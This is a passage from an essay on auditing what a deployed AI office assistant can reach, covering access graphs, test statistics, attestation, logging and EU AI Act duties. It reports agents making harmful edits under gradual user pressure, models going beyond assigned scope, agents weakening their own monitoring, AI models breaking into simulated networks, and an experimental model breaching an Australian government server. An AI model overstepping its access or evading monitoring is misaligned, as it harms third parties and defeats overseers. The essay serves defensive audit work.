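An analyser checks only the resources somebody has entered. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* states that the internal analysis covers only the resources a customer selects, and produces no findings for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. The customer might select the personnel database but forget last year's export of it, a spreadsheet in the recordings folder. The assistant can read that folder, so it could still reach personnel data after the customer cut the connection to the ticketing agent, and the analysis would miss this. Auditors can find some forgotten databases by comparing the list of selected resources with the company's cloud bills, but a spreadsheet costs almost nothing to store, so finding it requires searching the folders.

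The calculation also assumes that software enforces its own rules. A flaw in the ticketing system could let the assistant read records without permission, and the flaw would not appear in any policy. The auditor can partly allow for this by assuming that an attacker controls a given server, adding the arrows that would follow, and running the query again. This can show the deployer that one flaw in an ordinary web server would open the personnel database, even if no such flaw is known.

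A deployer can't see inside systems that belong to someone else. When AWS's analyser finds that an outside account has access to a customer's storage, it can't determine which people or programs in that account could use it. It reports the access anyway, and if it can't determine whether a policy lets an outsider in, it risks a false alarm rather than a miss. The draft reach rule applies the same caution to agents that another company runs. The resulting graph will contain paths that don't exist, and the deployer will have to get evidence from the other company or cut the connection.

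Finally, every result describes the configuration at a single moment. AWS may take up to 30 minutes after a policy change to update its findings about outside access, and up to 24 hours for some organisation-wide policies. Kazemian, Chang and colleagues found the same problem in networks in *Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (2013). Earlier tools could not keep up with changes because they first had to collect information from every device.

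Organisations can avoid the delay by running the query before they make a change. The investment firm Bridgewater Associates uses Tiros to check new network designs before deploying them, and Amazon has a tool that tests proposed changes to its organisation-wide policies. An administrator who wanted to connect the office assistant to another agent could submit the new connection in the same way and get an answer in seconds. But this works only for changes that somebody submits, so it will miss a new tool that an MCP server gains overnight.

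## What tests can show about a system's access limits

A query over an access graph covers every path in the graph but misses any that the graph leaves out, such as one through a spreadsheet that nobody listed or an unknown software flaw. A test can find these missing paths because it runs on the real system or a close copy. For the office assistant, testers could fill a copy of the personnel database with invented salaries, send the assistant hostile emails and check whether any of the salaries leave the company.

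One leaked salary proves that a path exists, even if the graph shows none. Finding no leak proves much less, because the testers may have sent the wrong emails, used too weak a model or stopped too early. Tests try only a few inputs, but they run on the system itself, while a proof covers every input to a simplified description of it.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Statistics can limit how often breaches would happen under the conditions of the test. Suppose that every run has the same probability *p* of a breach and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the result of another. The probability of seeing no breach in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

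(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

After 300 clean runs, the breach rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. If the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, that would mean 100 breaches a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 runs can't establish that. Lowering that upper limit to one breach a day would take about 30,000 clean runs.

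The calculation also assumes that the deployer reports every run. With a true breach rate of 1 per cent, a batch of 300 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no breaches. A deployer that ran ten batches would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one without a breach, and could show the auditor only that one. A regulator that accepts tests as evidence should therefore ask deployers to register each test in advance and hand over all the results.

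Repeating the same attack doesn't help much either. If the testers send ten different emails 30 times each, they learn quite a lot about those ten emails, but their 300 runs cover only ten attacks. Even if they picked the ten at random from all the attacks that matter, and all ten failed, 26 per cent of such attacks might still work.

### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers learn from failed emails, change the next attempt and reuse whatever works, so their attempts are not random or independent and the breach rate can rise over time. Once an attacker has found an email that works reliably, every later use of it may succeed, and the 1 per cent bound from the test no longer applies.

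Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can succeed by persisting. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent.

Testers can allow for this by letting skilled people, or a strong AI model, adapt their attacks during the test. Engineers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in their own research platform. When attacks adapt, testers have to count whole campaigns rather than single emails, because the attempts within a campaign depend on each other. After ten failed campaigns, the upper bound on the next one's chance of success is still 26 per cent, even if the attackers sent thousands of emails.

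Each test campaign also needs to give the agent a realistic amount of computing. Evaluators usually cap how much an agent may use on a task, and AISI found that raising those caps changes both how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast the best models appear to improve. If an agent doesn't get past its access limits under a low cap, the result may only show that the cap was too low.

### Agents under gradual pressure

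Attacks on agents can also come from insiders. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark, tested whether agents in an office would make a harmful change after a series of harmless requests. A simulated employee asked an agent to read and edit files over 4 to 20 turns, and at some point asked for something that would weaken a safeguard or falsify a record.

The benchmark has 157 such conversations, 135 of which contain at least one harmful request. Each ran in an isolated workspace without a network connection, and the agent could only list, read and write files. A run counted as a failure only if it left a file in a state defined beforehand as unsafe, such as a release policy that no longer required human approval, so an agent that agreed to a harmful request but changed nothing did not fail. Where a separate language model judged the result, it was given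 the files from before and after the change, but not the agent's reply or the name of the model being tested.

Across nine models, 44.4 per cent of the harmful requests succeeded. The rate ranged from 20.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In scenarios about loss of control, one of the systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, the average success rate was 93.3 per cent, and no model was below 70 per cent. Requests in the first turn succeeded less often than most later ones, and rates were highest between the third and tenth turns.

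The agents turned down only five of 1,020 harmless requests in high-stakes settings, so they were not just refusing or accepting everything. This check matters in any test of access limits because an agent that does nothing will never cause a breach. When Bisconti and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 through OpenAI's Codex software, the failure rate fell to 3.8 per cent, but the agent also did less of the legitimate work. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed in Anthropic's Claude Code, at 24.4 per cent. A model's safety can therefore depend on the software around it, and a failure rate may be low partly because the agent has stopped being useful.

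In each of these failures, the agent already had write access to every file it changed, so the benchmark measures what agents do with their access rather than how far that access extends. But some of the files were access rosters and approval rules. If a real system enforced the contents of those files, an agent could edit them to extend its own reach or someone else's. The draft reach rule covers this under its "change" condition, and the obvious remedy is to make such files read-only for the agent.

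The designs that track untrusted data would probably not have helped much, because the harmful request came from the agent's own user, whom those designs trust.

Several of the models in the benchmark were small and cheap, and all of them are now some way behind the best, so the percentages are a poor guide to an assistant running on a leading model in December 2026. However, newer models don't do better on every test of restraint. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an evaluation in which OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond their assigned scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0.0 per cent of the time. But in September 2026 AISI reported that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI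 models.

Both results can be correct, because the two evaluations tested the model in different situations. An auditor who had seen only OpenAI's result of zero might have concluded that the newer model stays within its limits. It seems safer to assume that such a result applies only to the scenarios tested, and to rely on barriers that hold even if the model tries to get past them.

### The Zero Energy network

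In November 2026 AISI tested whether models could get past such barriers. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. The hardest, called Zero Energy, represents the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months.

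Earlier ranges contained a weak route that the designers had planted for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with no planted route, whose designers had analysed likely threats and put the design through a security review. Its designers were in much the same position as a deployer who has checked the configuration carefully and believes no route remains.

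AISI tested three OpenAI models, with these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did original security research and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early.

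Twelve runs is a small sample, but all 12 succeeded, which by the same method as before implies a success rate of at least 78 per cent under the test's conditions, with 95 per cent confidence. Twelve failures would have been much less informative, since the success rate could still have been as high as 22 per cent. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

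Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after getting a first foothold. The network had automated security controls but no security team, so the test does not show whether the models could avoid detection or stay in the network once somebody was looking for them. The network was also smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access.

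The setup error matters less for AI agents than for outside attackers. An agent that works for a company usually runs inside its network or has an account there, so the company has already given it a foothold. The office assistant can run code under a service account, which is more than the models in the test had. The test's lack of cloud systems is a bigger difference, because the assistant's service account is in the cloud and Zero Energy provides no direct evidence of how well a cloud provider's own barriers would hold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

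AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and gives a more permissive version only to approved security users. Anyone estimating how likely the public model is to break into a company should account for those safeguards. But an auditor checking whether the network itself would stop the model needs the result without them.

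The result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model can meet OpenAI's definition by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

### A path that opens with the next model

GPT-6 Astra succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, although Zero Energy had gained no new connection in between. An auditor who had tested Zero Energy only with GPT-5.6 Sol might have reported that the company's research was out of reach, and the report would have been wrong as soon as somebody used the next model. GPT-5.6 Sol was still recent at the time, as OpenAI had released it in July.

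The reach set, *R*(*a*), stays the same whichever model the assistant uses, but it leaves out routes that depend on an unknown weakness. For those routes, a test can only show what a particular model reached.

AISI's earlier results show the same growth on a network that was easier to break into. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

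The rise from three to six could easily be chance. If the two versions were equally able, a gap at least that large would appear in more than a third of comparisons. There is stronger evidence of improvement on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, where the later version completed 3 of 10 attempts and no earlier model had completed any. An auditor should therefore record a model's exact version, because two versions may share a name.

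Other testers have also found a large difference between the two generations of OpenAI models. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, where success can mean finding a flaw that nobody knew about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
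| Elite | 0% | 0% |

It would be unwise to assume that the zeros in the last row will persist, given how the other rows changed in one generation. Yet a deployer would like to present this kind of result as proof that its defences are good enough.

The tools around a model can matter as much as the model. The consultancy Booz Allen ran several models against a test network and scored them using the network's logs rather than the models' own accounts of what they had done. Only Claude Mythos took over the network without credentials. Yet The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that an inexpensive addition removed the differences between the models. A company that tests its assistant's model with a bare set of tools may therefore underestimate what it could reach with better ones.

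### How long a clean result lasts

AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task models complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year. Later models have exceeded this trend, so the results of a yearly test would be badly out of date before the next one.

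Attackers can benefit without access to the newest closed models. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the closed models' more recent jumps. If they keep pace, companies might have until about mid-2027 before attackers can download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra.

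Running the models is already cheap. A 100-million-token test on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. An auditor could afford 300 runs with the cheapest model for about $357, but a clean result would be little evidence of what the stronger ones could do.

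Strong models also make the tests riskier. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The evaluators presumably believed their test environments were sealed. A deployer should therefore test on an isolated copy of the system with invented data, and check the copy's connections first.

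### What a clean result has to specify

Testers who report that a deployment did not reach something have to name the model, tools and budget they used, the configuration they tested and the number of runs. For the office assistant, a usable finding might be that GPT-6.2 Astra read no record in the personnel database in 300 independent runs on the configuration of 1 December 2026. The testers would also report that the model ran with its safeguards off, could use the assistant's own mailbox and code runner, and had up to 48 hours and $500 of computing per run.

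This supports an upper bound of about 1 per cent for that model with those tools and that budget. It does not cover the model's successor, a version of the assistant with a browser, or an attacker willing to spend $5,000. The draft reach rule treated a change of model as a good reason to repeat tests. After Zero Energy, a stricter rule seems justified: a deployer that relies on a clean test must repeat it before switching to a more capable model. The deployer should also repeat it when a much stronger model becomes available to outsiders, even if its own assistant stays the same.

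The testers should also show that they would have found a path if one existed. They can open a known path in a second copy of the system and run the same test there. If the model misses that path, its failure to find one in the real configuration is weak evidence that the configuration is safe.

The 300 runs in the example could cost up to $150,000, which is too much for most small firms. A vendor could test a standard configuration once for all its customers, but the result would hold only for those who left it unchanged. A firm with its own configuration would do better to compute the access graph first, then spend its testing budget on the barriers it assumed would work when computing the graph. If the customer keeps the ticketing agent connected and relies on a filter to remove salaries from the agent's answers, it should test the filter first.

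## Checking that the audited configuration is the one running

Suppose an auditor finishes work on the office assistant on 1 December. The customer has cut the connection to the ticketing agent, the access graph contains no path to the personnel database, and 300 test runs on a copy have found none. On 2 December an administrator switches on a company search connector so that staff can ask the assistant to find documents. The connector's own account can read every internal database, so the assistant can reach the salaries again. The audit report is still correct about 1 December, but it no longer describes the running system, and the customer may go on showing it to people for a year.

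Engineers call this configuration drift. In the example, the model, the vendor's software and the system prompt all stayed the same, so checking them would not have revealed it.

An agent's behaviour can also drift while its settings stay the same, for example as it accumulates memories. Nannini and colleagues discuss when such drift becomes a "substantial modification" under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, broadly a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A new connector is easier to detect, because it shows up when the current settings are compared with the old ones.

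The auditor can make it easier to check whether the settings have changed since the audit by including a cryptographic hash of the reviewed settings file in the report. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash. Anyone with a later export of the settings can compute its hash and see whether the two match. But the later export usually comes from the customer, who could hide a new connector by handing over the old file.

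### Remote attestation

Remote attestation relies on a signature from the machine's hardware instead of the customer's word. In the office assistant example, the obvious thing to attest is a gateway, a small server between the model and its tools that holds the assistant's credentials and a list of permitted tools. The process has four steps:

1. The machine measures its software. As it starts, each component computes the hash of the next one before running it, beginning with code built into the hardware. A protected register combines the hashes by the rule *m*′ = *H*(*m* ‖ *c*), where *m* is the old value, *c* is the hash of the new component, ‖ joins the two and *H* is the hash function. The final value depends on every component and on their order, and software cannot reset it without restarting the machine.
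2. The hardware signs the measurement. The verifier, which is whoever wants the evidence, sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register's value. The signing key never leaves the chip, and a certificate from the manufacturer links the key to genuine hardware. The random number stops the customer from reusing yesterday's signature.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a published reference value, which the auditor has computed from the software under review.
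4. If the two match, a key service releases the assistant's credentials, encrypted so that only that gateway can read them. If they don't match, the gateway gets nothing and can't open the mailbox or any other resource.

The fourth step can block a changed configuration as well as detect it, but only if the machine measures the part that changed. If the gateway reads its tool list from an ordinary file after starting, the connector added on 2 December does not change the measurement. The customer would have to include the list in the measured software and make the gateway accept a new list only when it restarts. The new connector would then cause a mismatch, and the assistant would stop working until somebody approved a new reference value. The credentials should also expire quickly, perhaps after an hour, because a gateway that matched on Monday could otherwise keep using them on Tuesday.

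Stopping the assistant at every small change would be a nuisance, so the customer could have a policy analyser check each proposed change and automatically approve any that wouldn't let the assistant reach a listed resource it couldn't reach before.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses all four steps in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's servers. A dedicated processor in each server, the Secure Enclave, verifies the software at startup and attests to the server's software and configuration, according to Apple's security guide (quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*). Apple has also promised to publish the software images of every production version and list them in an append-only log, where it can add entries but can't quietly change old ones (quoted in Willison, 2024).

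In PCC, the user's device is the verifier. According to Apple's announcement, reproduced in a post on ComputerBase, the device encrypts a request's key only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log. A server running any other software could receive the request but couldn't read it.

Apple also tries to prevent configuration drift after startup. *Private Cloud Compute* requires that Apple's staff have no privileged access that would let them bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage, and it prohibits anyone from widening the staff's existing access by loading more software. Few offices could accept such a rule for an assistant, because administrators routinely add connectors.

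### Attested audits

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose using attestation to audit models. A developer and an auditor who don't trust each other use protected hardware, into which the developer loads a model and the auditor loads test questions. Neither has to reveal what they loaded, so the model's weights stay private and the developer can't train the model on the questions. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, and users can later verify that they are using the model that passed. A prototype ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

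The same arrangement could work for access graphs. A customer could load its graph, the auditor could load the query, and the hardware could sign the answer together with a hash of the graph. The auditor would never see the customer's server names, which would reduce the worry that a complete graph shows an attacker how to get in. But the signature would prove only that the query gave that answer on that graph. If the customer left the search connector out of the graph, the hardware would still sign a false "no path" answer.

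### What attestation leaves out

An attested gateway gives no evidence about the services it calls. If another team lets the search connector read a second database, the gateway's measurement stays the same. Apple requires that PCC's core protections not depend on outside components, but an office assistant is useful only because it works with other systems. Each of those systems would need its own attestation, and few business software vendors are likely to offer one. The auditor would have to examine any system without one separately or assume the worst about it, as under the draft reach rule.

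Attestation also identifies the code that is running without showing that it is free of flaws. A gateway with a serious flaw will still match its reference value if the flaw was there when the auditor computed the value. Prompt injection does not affect the match either, because it changes the text the model reads, not the software. Publishing the code helps because outsiders can look for flaws. Apple has released tools that let researchers run Private Cloud Compute (PCC) software on a Mac.

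The hardware can also fail, and someone has to control its keys. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) praises Apple's secure startup process but expects attestation to give users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also writes the software and runs the servers, so its signature offers little protection against Apple itself. The office assistant's customer is somewhat better protected if the chip maker, cloud provider and software vendor are separate companies.

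Attestation is also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted keys that let them forge attestations. The equipment cost less than $1,000. A regulator should therefore give less weight to attestation from a machine in the customer's own building than from one in a large cloud data centre, where the customer can't reach the hardware.

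### What logs can show

Attestation identifies the software that was running, and logs record what happened while it ran. An access log records events such as reading a file, so one entry showing that the assistant read the personnel database refutes a claim that it couldn't. A log with no such entry is weaker evidence that the assistant couldn't read the database, because it may have had access that it never used.

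A change log records each change to permissions, tools and connections, so an auditor can use it to check what a deployment could reach over a whole period instead of on one day. If the auditor has the settings of 1 September and a record of every later change, they can rebuild the settings after each change and run the query again. The rebuilt settings for the last day should match a fresh export. If they don't, the log is missing a change. If they do, the log could still be missing changes that cancelled each other out.

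Access logs come from several places, and each misses something:

| Where the log comes from | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or gateway | The user's request, the model's output and each tool call | Connections that the agent's code opens without using the gateway |
| Database | Each query and the account that made it | The agent or person behind a shared account, and any reading of copies kept elsewhere |
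| Network | Each connection's source, destination and size | The content of encrypted traffic |

An agent-side log is the best of these for finding out why something happened, because it includes the email or request that prompted a tool call. But a database log is better evidence that nothing happened, since it covers every route into the database, including those the agent's developer didn't know about. In the example, the database would record the search connector's account, not the assistant's. The connector would need to pass along an identifier for the original request so the auditor could match the database entry to that request.

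Comparing the logs can reveal paths that are missing from the graph. Suppose the database log for a week contains 412 queries from the connector's account, but only 405 of them appear in the logs of the assistant and other known users. The other seven may have come from a program that nobody has entered in the graph.

These checks don't work if the agent can edit the logs. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current models are still fairly bad at hiding their misbehaviour from human reviewers, but that monitoring a hostile agent helps only if the agent can't subvert it. Rein therefore wants companies to protect the systems that record and display an agent's actions as critical security infrastructure. OpenAI has already described agents that weakened their own monitoring.

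The office assistant can run code under a cloud service account, so its logs should go to a separate account that the service account can't change. Each entry can also include the hash of the one before it, so that altering an old entry breaks every later link. If the customer sends the newest hash to the auditor each day, nobody can rebuild the chain unnoticed. The chain protects only recorded entries, so it can't show that logging was off for an hour.

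Rein also advises treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted input. If a second AI model reviews the office assistant's logs, a stranger's email in those logs could contain an instruction aimed at the reviewer.

### The logging duty in Article 12

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of each use and the database searched. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

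The article does not expressly require a record of every permission change, or storage that the system can't alter. An authority could argue that a new connector belongs in the log because it is relevant to spotting a substantial modification. The standards may settle some of this. Nannini and colleagues list two relevant drafts, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970, which covers only logging.

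Six months is also a short time to keep evidence about reach. If an administrator added a connector in January and removed it in March, an auditor who came each December might find no trace of either change. A reach rule with yearly checks would need to require that change logs be kept for more than a year. Change logs are small and contain much less personal data than transcripts, so keeping them longer should be fairly cheap and raise few privacy problems.

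### How much access auditors get

How soon an auditor would discover the search connector depends on the access the customer grants:

| Auditor's access | What the auditor can check | When the connector would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the customer's account is complete and consistent | When the customer updates its documents |
| Read access to the configuration | Whether the documents match the settings | At the next visit |
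| Live queries | Whether a path exists at a time the auditor chooses | At the next query |
| Continuous monitoring | Each recorded change | Within minutes or hours |

The first step up, from documents to read access, probably brings the largest gain. An auditor with a read-only account can export the settings directly from the cloud provider, which makes it much harder for the customer to hand over an old file. That account also adds to the access graph, so it should have access to the permissions but not to the salaries they protect.

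Evaluators of advanced AI models have had different kinds of access. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from one document, Anthropic's internal risk report, and they describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

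OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

A single visit isn't enough to check this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. Testing a finished model can't assess those controls. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment of internal agents' permissions and security controls, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate urgent findings. Escalation matters because the next quarterly report could come almost three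 months after somebody switches on the search connector.

An auditor of the office assistant has a narrower question to answer than these evaluators do, and so doesn't need to see model weights, training plans or staff discussions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's stated claims, and "this assistant cannot read the personnel database" is well suited to this. For a small firm, continuous monitoring could be a program that repeats the query after every change and alerts the auditor only when the answer changes.

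### What regulators can demand

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, authorities will be able to obtain a provider's technical documentation and, on a reasoned request, the logs the provider controls. Under Article 74, they will also be able to access the data used to train and test the system, remotely where appropriate. An authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other checks or found them insufficient.

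Those rights are mostly against providers, while the settings that determine reach usually belong to the deployer. Article 74 partly closes this gap by extending general product-surveillance powers to deployers, so an authority can also require technical information from them and inspect their premises. Together, these powers let an authority obtain documents and read access, and perhaps run an occasional live query. They do not clearly give it a permanent connection to a company's settings.

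Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. That access could help it find out what the model can do, but not which databases a particular customer has connected to it.

The office assistant is outside the high-risk category, so a data protection authority may be better placed to investigate it. The GDPR lets such an authority demand access to premises, equipment, and the personal data and other information it needs.

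### A specimen audit statement

Several practices in METR's publications are worth copying in an audit statement about reach. METR's report on four companies gives the exact dates of its assessment, 16 February to 16 March 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues state what they had access to and disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

The transparency rules in the approach to risk assessment that METR published in October 2026 are a useful model for handling secrets. In METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that it had been removed and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A company could reasonably hide its server names from the public under the same terms.

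The specimen below is for the office assistant as it was before the search connector. All its details are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the office assistant could read any record in the personnel database, directly or through other accounts, tools or agents. |
| Configuration | The gateway software, tool list, account permissions and network rules exported at 12:00 on 1 December 2026, with a hash beginning 7c1e9a40. The gateway's attestation matched the reference value for its software and tool list. |
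| Period | From 00:00 on 1 September to 12:00 on 1 December 2026. |
| Access | The auditor had read-only access to settings and logs and ran its own queries. The customer removed server names from the public version. The finding does not depend on them. |
| Method | The auditor computed the access graph for 1 September and again after each of 46 recorded changes. It compared the database's query log with the logs of all known users and searched the recordings folder for copies of personnel data. It also ran 300 tests with GPT-6.2 Astra on an isolated copy of the final configuration, with up to 48 hours and $500 of computing per run. |
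| Finding | The auditor found no path to the database at any point in the period and no sign that the assistant had read it. No test run read a record, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the breach rate is about 1 per cent for that model under those conditions. |
| Exclusions | Unknown software flaws, attacks on the hardware, changes that nobody recorded, copies of personnel data outside the folders searched, and the internal systems of the email provider. |
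| Expiry | The finding does not apply to any configuration with a different hash, or to any time after the end of the period. |

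## What incidents and surveys show about the access of deployed agents

Few companies publish anything like the specimen audit statement, so outsiders learn what real agents can access mostly from incidents and surveys. An incident is good evidence that an access path existed, because somebody or something used it. It is harder to tell whether any rule would have singled out the deployment beforehand.

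### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model was supposed to use published statistics to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had live internet access and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and it breached an Australian government service. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its own response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), most of which is reproduced in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

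The model had trouble finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, describes how the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It then ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

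The model started with ordinary web access and ended up running commands on a government server. An auditor who drew its access graph from OpenAI's settings would have included the public web but not Medicare's internal files, because reaching those files depended on a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about.

OpenAI's agents used other kinds of access at three more Australian sites. They found an exposed key to a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results. The stolen-credential rule from the office assistant's graph describes this path well, but only somebody who knew about the key could have included the path in such a graph. At the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, the public mapping tool gives visitors' browsers credentials for their requests. The agents used these credentials to retrieve the system's configuration and logs, and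 it is debatable whether this was a break-in. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to bypass the access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breaches were "not super sophisticated" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). This is not very reassuring, because weaker models may also be able to carry out a simple attack.

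OpenAI responded partly by reducing what its models can reach. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company blocked live internet access in these research environments and now serves web pages from stored copies. A model can read a stored copy of the Medicare page but can't use it to send a command to the server. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and expects that it would now detect such activity and alert staff.

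### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose title uses Singapore dollars, summarises the exchange's initial report. The attack had four main steps:

1. In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
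2. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a company that did not exist and downloaded malicious code.
3. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. Nine days later they used one wallet developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script.

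According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the script targeted the service that signs transfers out of the wallets. In four minutes the thieves took 233.46 million XRP from five wallets, and they later took other cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin. By 3 November about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. Binance has pledged to cover customers' losses. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

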